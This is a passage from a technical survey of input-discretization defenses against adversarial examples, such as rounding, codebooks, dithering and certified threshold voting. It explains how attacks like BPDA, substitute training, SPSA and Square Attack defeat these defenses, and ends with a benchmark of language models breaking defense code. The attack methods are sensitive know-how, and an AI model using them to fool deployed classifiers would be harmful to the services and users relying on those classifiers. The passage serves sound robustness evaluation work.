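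An attacker can reach far more discretized images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The 47 exposed pixels in the median MNIST image give 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 10¹⁴. For the median CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colors, Chen and colleagues calculated 300²⁷⁶ combinations, or about 10⁶⁸⁴.

### Accuracy under an adaptive attack

Chen and colleagues then attacked the codebooks and ordinary rounding with BPDA. Their stand-in for the discretization was a weighted average of all the codewords, with more weight on those near the pixel. They also used two datasets that fall between MNIST and ImageNet in difficulty: Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB, which has photographs of German traffic signs. These are the accuracies under attack without retraining the networks on discretized images. The greyscale datasets had 2 levels or codewords, and the color datasets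 had 8 levels per channel or 500 codewords:

| Images and training | ε | No discretization | Rounding | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 92.7% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.0% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 71.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 4.2% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
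| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 45.5% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 16.0% |

Fitting the levels to the data hardly helped. It couldn't help on MNIST, because the algorithm picks values near black and white, which 1-bit rounding already uses. On CIFAR-10, both methods left the ordinary network with about 9% accuracy at a quarter of the usual budget and raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The gain was larger on ImageNet, but from a very low starting point, because the adversarially trained network there had little resistance to iterative attacks.

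The largest improvements on CIFAR-10 came from retraining an ordinary network on very coarse images. With 1 bit per channel, its accuracy was 80.4% on clean images and 46.4% under attack at 2/255. With a codebook of two colors, its accuracy was 68.5% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. The adversarially trained network without rounding had about the same accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%.

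### Why wide buckets cost accuracy

The guarantee requires a gap of width 2ε around every bucket boundary that contains no pixel values. Photographs have no such gaps, so a defender can only reduce the number of pixels an attacker can push across a boundary by using fewer boundaries. This makes the buckets wider, which merges images with different labels.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with one-pixel images whose class alternates along the brightness scale. Suppose the scale is divided into 100 stripes, each 0.01 wide, that alternate between cat and dog. With 10 buckets, each bucket contains five cat stripes and five dog stripes, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With 100 buckets, a classifier can label every image correctly, but an attacker can reach a stripe of the other class by changing the pixel's brightness by 0.01.

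They argue that an ordinary network divides the space of images in a similar way, with small regions of wrong labels close to almost every image. Buckets fine enough to preserve accuracy leave an attacker many discretized images to choose from, and one of them probably falls in such a region. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it assumes the network behind the discretization is fragile. Adversarial training can make the network less fragile, but then most of the robustness comes from the training. In their experiments, adversarial training on discretized CIFAR-10 images gave nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images and less than 50% on the test images, so discretization did not close the gap that adversarial training usually leaves between training images and new ones.

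### Thresholds that the network learns

In *Spartan Networks* (Menet, Gagnon and colleagues, 2018), the network learns its own thresholds. Each filter in the first layer computes wx + b for a pixel x and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. When w is positive, the filter outputs 1 for pixel values above the threshold −b/w, and several filters with different thresholds produce a thermometer code. A penalty on the number of ones trains the layer to pass on as little information as possible, while the usual classification loss prevents it from discarding everything.

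The step function has a zero gradient, so Menet and colleagues trained the layer by using the slope of a smooth function, such as the arctangent, in the backward pass. On MNIST, training switched off two of the four filters in one of their networks, and black and white were enough for it to recognize digits. A Spartan network was about 20 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network under attack at ε = 0.3, and about half a point less accurate on clean images.

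Menet and colleagues did not test the network with an adaptive attack. They made FGSM examples on a separate substitute network and transferred them, although they pointed out that BPDA resembled their training method. A white-box attacker could attack the thresholds using the same slopes that trained them. They also estimated that a bank reading checks would benefit from the network if at least one misread check in 7,200 was fraudulent, but the estimate assumes the fraudsters use only this transferred FGSM attack.

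### Adding noise before the discretization

With a fixed cutoff, an attacker can fully control whether a pixel near the cutoff becomes black or white. If the cutoff is 0.5, moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 always turns it from black to white. If the defense first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same change only raises the probability of white from 47% to 53%.

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) builds a defense on this effect. For each image, the defense picks a small palette from a noisy sample of the image's own pixels, favoring colors that are far apart. It then adds noise to every pixel, replaces the pixel with the nearest palette color and passes the result to an existing classifier. The defense can repeat this many times and return the most frequent label.

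They also derived a guarantee from information theory. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the random images that the defense produces from the clean image and from the attacked one. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Let M be the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. An attack can lower M by at most √(2D), whatever the classifier, so the correct label stays the most likely one if

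$$D < \frac{M^2}{2}$$

(The paper's proposition prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the derivation before it is correct.) M can't exceed 1, so D must be below 0.5. With noise of standard deviation σ and no palette, the bound on D is nε²/(2σ²) for an image with n color values. For a 299-by-299 color image with σ = 32 levels and ε = 1 level, the bound is 131. Zhang and Liang report that the palette reduces the bound to about a third, which is still far too large. On ImageNet, their guarantee is useful only for ε below 0.1 levels, which is less than the smallest possible change to a stored 8-bit image, one level.

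Zhang and Liang did use an adaptive attack. Like Chen and colleagues, they replaced the choice of the nearest color with a smooth weighted average, and they averaged the gradient over 100 random draws at each step. These are the accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε in levels out of 255:

| Defense | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
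| Noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then nearest palette color | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At ε = 1, noise alone did as well as the full defense, but at ε = 4 the palette added 18 points. Giving each image its own palette also helped. With eight fixed colors instead, the smooth version of the defense lost about 9 points at ε = 1 and 15 at ε = 4.

These accuracies are upper bounds, and probably loose ones, because the attack took only 10 steps, while Athalye and colleagues needed at least 100 for their attacks to converge. The defense also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 97.1% to 88.6% in a separate test with half as much noise and an adversarially trained classifier.

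*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested a randomized form of bit-depth reduction on 100 ImageNet images by attacking it with BPDA and averaging over the random choices. Ordinary bit-depth reduction failed at an ℓ2 distortion below 0.02. Against the randomized version, the attack needed more than 0.025 at one setting and more than 0.035 at another. Randomization thus increased the required distortion by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, but the attack still found confident adversarial examples.

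### Discretization defenses from 2026

Researchers still propose new forms of input discretization. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, put Floyd-Steinberg dithering in front of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that many applications reuse without retraining. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighboring pixels that it has not yet processed, which preserves the average brightness of an area. They attacked the undefended model at ε = 3/255 with PGD and with SIA, an attack that randomly transforms the image at every step so that its perturbations survive preprocessing. These are the classification accuracies:

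| Preprocessing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering to 20 levels | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| Blur alone | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Dithering keeps more of the image than rounding to the same number of levels, so the model is more accurate on clean images. But both attacks are static, and under PGD a simple blur did slightly better than dithering to 3 levels. A blur has an exact gradient and is easy to attack directly, so high accuracy in this test is weak evidence of white-box robustness.

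Belousov and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with a straight-through estimator and concluded that the defense remained robust in the worst case. Their worst case was the most damaging of ten settings, so a better attack could do more damage. The straight-through estimator may be a poor approximation here because it treats each pixel separately, while dithering lets a change in one pixel affect many others.

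Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *QCLR*, apply discretization to recognizing human actions from the 3D coordinates of a person's joints. They round each coordinate to a multiple of 0.1 and later replace some of the network's internal features with entries from learned codebooks. They credit the resulting robustness both to absorbing small changes and to "breaking the gradient propagation". Only absorbing small changes protects against a competent attacker, who can get around the broken gradients with the same straight-through estimator used to train the network. The paper also reports gains against attacks that use no gradients, which is better evidence, but rounding can stall some of these attacks too, because very small trial changes have no effect on the output.

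### A certificate from voting over thresholds

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, obtained a useful guarantee on photographs by discretizing each image in many different ways. Their guarantee limits the ℓ1 size of a perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

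1. Draw a threshold sᵢ for each color value xᵢ, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5.
2. If sᵢ is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts. Replace xᵢ with the middle of the part that contains it. If sᵢ is 1 or more, replace xᵢ with 0.5, which gives no information about it.
3. Classify the resulting image with a network trained on such images.
4. Repeat with other thresholds, and return the label with the most votes.

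A change of δᵢ to one value affects the discretized image only if the threshold lies between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that at least one value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities:

$$P(\text{discretized image changes}) \le \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

An attack can therefore take at most this share of the votes from the leading label and give at most the same share to the runner-up. A label that leads by a share d of the votes stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than λd. At the highest noise level tested, λ is about 6.06, so a label with 70% of the votes would stay ahead of a runner-up with 20% up to an ℓ1 distance of 3.0. But at that noise level, about 92% of the thresholds are above 1, so each vote uses an image in which most values are 0.5.

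The proof does not require independent thresholds, so Levine and Feizi fix the differences between them in advance and shift them all together. Only the size of the shift varies. Because 8-bit images have a limited number of pixel values, only about 3,100 shifts need checking even at that noise level. The method tries them all and counts the votes exactly, which takes 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. An earlier method that adds random noise to the pixels takes 13.44 seconds, and its certificates hold only with 99.9% probability.

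The certified accuracy in this table is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the method labels correctly and provably keeps correct within the given ℓ1 distance. Each figure is for the best setting at that distance:

| ℓ1 distance | Certified, threshold voting | Clean accuracy at that setting | Certified, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 81.5% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.1% | 77.9% | 60.4% |
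| 2.0 | 51.3% | 68.0% | 47.1% |
| 4.0 | 36.5% | 55.0% | 27.1% |

BPDA can't overturn these results the way it overturned the 79% accuracy reported for thermometer encoding, which was only an upper bound. A certified accuracy is a lower bound that covers every perturbation within the stated distance, including those that no known attack can find. The proof doesn't use the network's gradients, so masking them can't inflate the result.

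But the certificate does not cover the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an ℓ1 distance of 95, while the largest distance in the table is 4. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 4 changes each value by only a third of one pixel level. Levine and Feizi leave open whether similar methods can work for distances other than ℓ1.

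## Testing a discretization defense

Few discretization defenses come with a certificate. For the others, an evaluator has to attack the defense and report the accuracy that is left, which is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Testing in this order gives the bound a good chance of being close to the truth:

1. State the claim, including the dataset, the distance, the budget and what the attacker knows.
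2. Attack the whole defense with BPDA, starting from the original images, until more steps no longer help.
3. Run attacks that need no gradient of the defended model. These use examples from other networks, substitute models or direct queries.
4. Count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

### Stating the claim and counting the failures

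A testable claim is specific. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. They think a realistic claim should hold against an attacker who knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. The designers should also publish every setting, preferably with the code and the trained network. For a discretization defense, the settings include the number of levels and the boundary positions. If the designers change any of this after the test, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version.

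A claim about a defense that makes random choices must also define what counts as a failure. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) attacked an MNIST defense that sets a random half of the pixels to zero. At a budget of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 94 of 100 images when success meant fooling the network in more than 50 of 100 runs, but on only 75 when it meant more than 90 runs.

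Step 4 combines the attacks image by image. For a set of attacks A and N test images, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[c(a(x)) = c^*(x)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 only if the classifier still gives the correct label after every attack. Suppose BPDA fools images 1 to 6 out of ten, and a query-based attack fools images 4 to 8. Separately they leave 40% and 50% accuracy, but together they leave only 20%. Reporting only the more damaging attack would double the apparent robustness, from 20% to 40%.

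The last step tests the attack. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey image. The classifier gives this image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy at 0.5 is higher, the attack is failing.

A discretized model's accuracy can stay flat as the perturbation budget grows even when the attack is working, because rounding removes changes that stay within a bucket. The evaluator can check for this by counting how many pixel values can reach another bucket at each budget. If that count doubles and accuracy doesn't fall, the attack has probably stalled.

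Software for some of these tests has existed for years. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* includes feature squeezing and thermometer encoding, though a defense's inclusion is not evidence that it works. It also has attacks that need no gradients, such as ZOO and the Boundary Attack, and a wrapper for averaging over random transformations.

### Examples from other networks

The gradient-free test that takes the least compute is a transfer attack, but most transfer attacks are weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) observes that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they started training from different random weights, so adversarial examples made for one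 may fail on the other.

Hashemi and colleagues made transfer much more effective by training the other network to imitate the defended one. Their attack, stochastic substitute training (SST), requires the defended model's logits but no knowledge of its weights or even of the defense. Against thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10, it worked like this:

1. Make eight copies of the 10,000 test images and add uniform random noise to each copy, with a wider range for each successive copy.
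2. Send all the noisy images to the defended network and record its logits.
3. Train an ordinary network, the substitute, to give the same logits for the same images.
4. Run a Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute. After every step, submit the current image to the defended network, and keep the successful image nearest to the original.

With r as the noise and K as the number of classes, the substitute's training loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits:

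$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} \left(Z_j^{\text{defended}}(x_i + r_i) - Z_j^{\text{substitute}}(x_i + r_i)\right)^2$$

The noise lets this attack work despite the flat gradient. With 16 levels, noise of up to 16/255 in either direction moves about half of uniformly distributed values into another bucket. This changes the defended network's logits, and the substitute learns which input changes raise or lower each class's logit. The substitute has no rounding step, so backpropagation through it gives a usable gradient. In a test on an undefended MNIST network, the adversarial examples had an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.57 when the substitute trained on noisy copies and 3.10 when it trained on copies without noise. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.25.

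Hashemi and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained thermometer network of Athalye and colleagues, which has 88.59% clean accuracy. They used the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly and compared SST with two older attacks. The first trains a substitute using only the labels that the target network returns, starting from 150 images, and then takes a single FGSM step. The second makes examples that fool four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at once and never queries the target.

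| Attack on the thermometer network | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on labels, ε = 8/255 | 1% | 1.73 |
| Substitute trained on labels, ε = 32/255 | 32% | 6.83 |
| Substitute trained on labels, ε = 64/255 | 69% | 13.12 |
| Four ordinary networks, smallest distortion | 4% | 2.01 |
| Four ordinary networks, largest distortion | 39% | 7.47 |
| SST, one substitute | 96–99% | 3.45–3.54 |
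| SST, four substitutes | 100% | 2.79 |

The result of a transfer test depends heavily on where the examples come from. An evaluator who ran only the label-based attack at the usual budget would have concluded that the defense stops 99% of black-box attacks. But at the same budget, examples from an adversarially trained network made Buckman and colleagues' thermometer network misclassify about a quarter of the images it otherwise got right.

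SST reached its 100% success rate with no limit on the change to each pixel, so that rate doesn't mean that the network has zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Even changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distortion of only 1.74, so the average SST example lies well outside the usual budget. BPDA's result of 30% accuracy within the budget is more informative. To lower that figure, an evaluator would have to run SST with each change clipped to ε during the search, not afterwards.

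The attack also needs many queries. Each substitute requires 80,000 responses from the target, and the search can submit another 1,800 images for every adversarial example. This matters little to an evaluator who has the model, but the operator of a public service might notice the queries.

SST may have more trouble with very coarse rounding. It was less successful against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, fooling it on 80% of only 15 MNIST images. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the generator removed much of the noise, so the logits varied too little for the substitute to learn from them. One-bit rounding would also remove the noise from black and white pixels, unless the noise exceeded 0.5.

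### Querying the defended model

An attacker who can query the defended model doesn't need a substitute. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the slope of the loss from pairs of queries. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses it to attack image classifiers. For each estimate, the attack draws a list v that assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel value, moves the whole image a distance h along v and against it, and compares the two losses:

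$$g = \frac{L(x + h v) - L(x - h v)}{2h} \, v$$

A single estimate is very noisy because every pixel changes at once. The attack averages many estimates with different v, which tends to cancel the effects of the other pixels on each pixel's estimate. It then takes a step along the average and projects the image back into the budget, as PGD does.

A zero gradient doesn't stop SPSA, because SPSA measures how the loss changes over steps of a finite size h, while a derivative describes an infinitely small change. For the earlier pixel at 0.471, with 3-bit rounding and a loss that rises by 3 per unit of the rounded value, h = 0.031 gives trial values of 0.502 and 0.440, which round to 0.571 and 0.429. The losses differ by 0.43, and dividing by the 0.062 between the trial values gives an estimated slope of 6.9. With h = 0.01, both trial values round to 0.429 and the estimated slope is zero.

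The evaluator should therefore choose h with the bucket width in mind. If pixel values are uniformly distributed and there are 16 levels, trial changes of 0.01 can move only 32% of them across a boundary, while changes of 0.031 can move 99%. At h = ε, the attack detects every pixel it can push into another bucket within the budget. Averaged over all positions in a bucket, the estimated slope for the 3-bit example is 3, the same as BPDA's. But SPSA measures the output of the real defense, so it doesn't need a good stand-in for it. This should make SPSA useful against dithering, for which a straight-through gradient may be a poor guide.

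SPSA's disadvantage is that it needs many queries. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran it for 40 steps with 8,192 samples per step on an adversarially trained network with ordinary pixel inputs. At two queries per sample, that is about 655,000 queries per image. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images, as expected when gradients are sound. If SPSA reduced accuracy much more than BPDA on a network that rounds its inputs, the likely cause would be that BPDA used a poor differentiable stand-in for the rounding.

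Square Attack doesn't estimate a slope at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search that uses the model's output scores. According to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), it tries to minimize the margin of the true class y over its strongest rival:

$$f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

The image is adversarial once this margin is negative. At each step, the attack picks a random square patch, changes the perturbation inside it and keeps the change if the margin falls. The patches get smaller on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the attack always uses the maximum budget, so under an ℓ∞ limit it moves pixel values up or down by about ε.

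These large moves suit discretized inputs. With 16 levels and ε = 0.031, a pixel can reach at most two buckets. If it can reach two, moving it up by ε puts it in one and moving it down by ε puts it in the other, so searching only these extremes covers every code available to the attacker. With 64 levels, the search could miss some codes, because buckets in the middle of the allowed range would contain neither extreme.

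Tramèr and colleagues broke k-Winners-Take-All, a different kind of discontinuous defense, by measuring how the loss changes over a distance. The defense keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. Its loss stays almost constant over a tiny distance and then jumps, much as it does behind a rounding step. The defense's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 13.1%, or 50.0% with adversarial training. The attack used 20,000 random perturbations per step to estimate the average slope, and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

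The printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the perturbed points, although the text describes finite differences, the method SPSA uses. Only finite differences would work against rounding, because backpropagating through rounding gives a zero gradient at each of the 20,000 points, so their average is also zero.

Hiding or rounding the output scores wouldn't make a defense safe either. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks that use only the predicted label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

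### Passing the warning signs

Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs can reveal a bad attack, but a mediocre attack can show none of them and still miss many adversarial examples. It may, for instance, do more damage with more steps and a larger perturbation budget, as a good attack would. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

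Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, looked for a counterexample. They chose Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns during adversarial training how strong it should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. Against the noisy networks they also used EOT, which averages the gradient over several noise samples at each step. These are the accuracies with one learned noise strength per layer:

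| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The ResNet-50 networks classified 100 ImageNet classes and the DeiT-S networks all 1,000. In every row, the noise seemed to help until the attack averaged over it, and then the noisy network did worse than the plain one. Most of the remaining accuracy must come from adversarial training, which both networks received.

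The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues took the passing checklist result from the designers' paper and did not repeat the five tests on their own ImageNet networks. The noisy networks were also more accurate on clean images, by 3.9 points for ResNet-50 at 4/255, so the noise may have traded some robustness for clean accuracy. Neither point makes the checklist reliable, since a gain that disappears under a better gradient estimate is not real robustness.

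The experiment used noise instead of rounding, but its design also applies to discretization. The evaluator should train a second copy of the network in the same way but without discretization, then test both against the strongest attacks. Otherwise, if the defense includes adversarial training, the evaluator could credit discretization with robustness that the training alone would have provided. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, though they concede that this may not catch every case either.

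### Why no fixed set of attacks is enough

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack by their own designers, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of all of them well below the published figures. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

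One of the thirteen, a detector called The Odds are Odd, resembles feature squeezing but uses random noise instead of rounding. It compares a network's logits before and after adding the noise, and rejects the image if they shift too much toward another class. It catches PGD examples because their abnormally high confidence makes their logits shift a lot under noise. It also catches Carlini-Wagner examples, which noise easily disturbs because they are only just misclassified. The original paper also tested PGD with EOT, which makes the examples resist noise but leaves them overconfident, and reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

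Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for an adversarial image x′ whose logits matched it:

$$\text{minimize } \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting examples had normal confidence and always fooled the classifier. The detector caught only 17% of them, and none when the attack also averaged this objective over the noise. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and EOT, though a reasonable standard set of attacks, would all have missed this weakness.

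Another defense passed its output through log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defense, but an attacker first had to notice it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one has to be designed for a specific defense.

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble behind the RobustBench leaderboard, follow gradients. If they used the true derivative of a rounding step, which is zero almost everywhere, they would do nothing, and the whole test would depend on the fourth, Square Attack. A BPDA gradient would make the other three usable, but the evaluator would have to choose an approximation of the rounding step suited to the particular defense.

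Later work has not ended the cycle of defenses and attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that no existing defense offers satisfactory scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness at once. It describes adversarial training as holding up under attack but scaling poorly to large models, and says that robustness to one type of attack does not carry over to others.

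### Can language models do the testing?

If each defense needs its own attack, a language model that can read code and run experiments might be able to build one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 75 implementations of defenses. Fifty-one are research code from 46 papers, including those on thermometer encoding and feature squeezing. The other 24 are course exercises that rewrite published defenses to make them easy to analyze. The language model gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images. A defense counts as broken if accuracy falls below half of its clean value.

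Their agent works in four stages: it gets the defense to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and then runs an iterative attack. Of 51 research defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the fourth. When it could run a defense but not make it differentiable, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable operation with no obvious substitute, which is the difficulty that discretization creates. In one case, it wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. It never found a correct way around obfuscated gradients.

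The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes partly from messy code. In the first version of the benchmark, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Even giving the model a published attack on the defense did not raise the success rate much.

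A perfect attacker would not score 100% on this benchmark either. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a very good attack on it would count as a failure. The scores also date from 2025, and language models have improved considerably since, so current ones would probably break more of the defenses.
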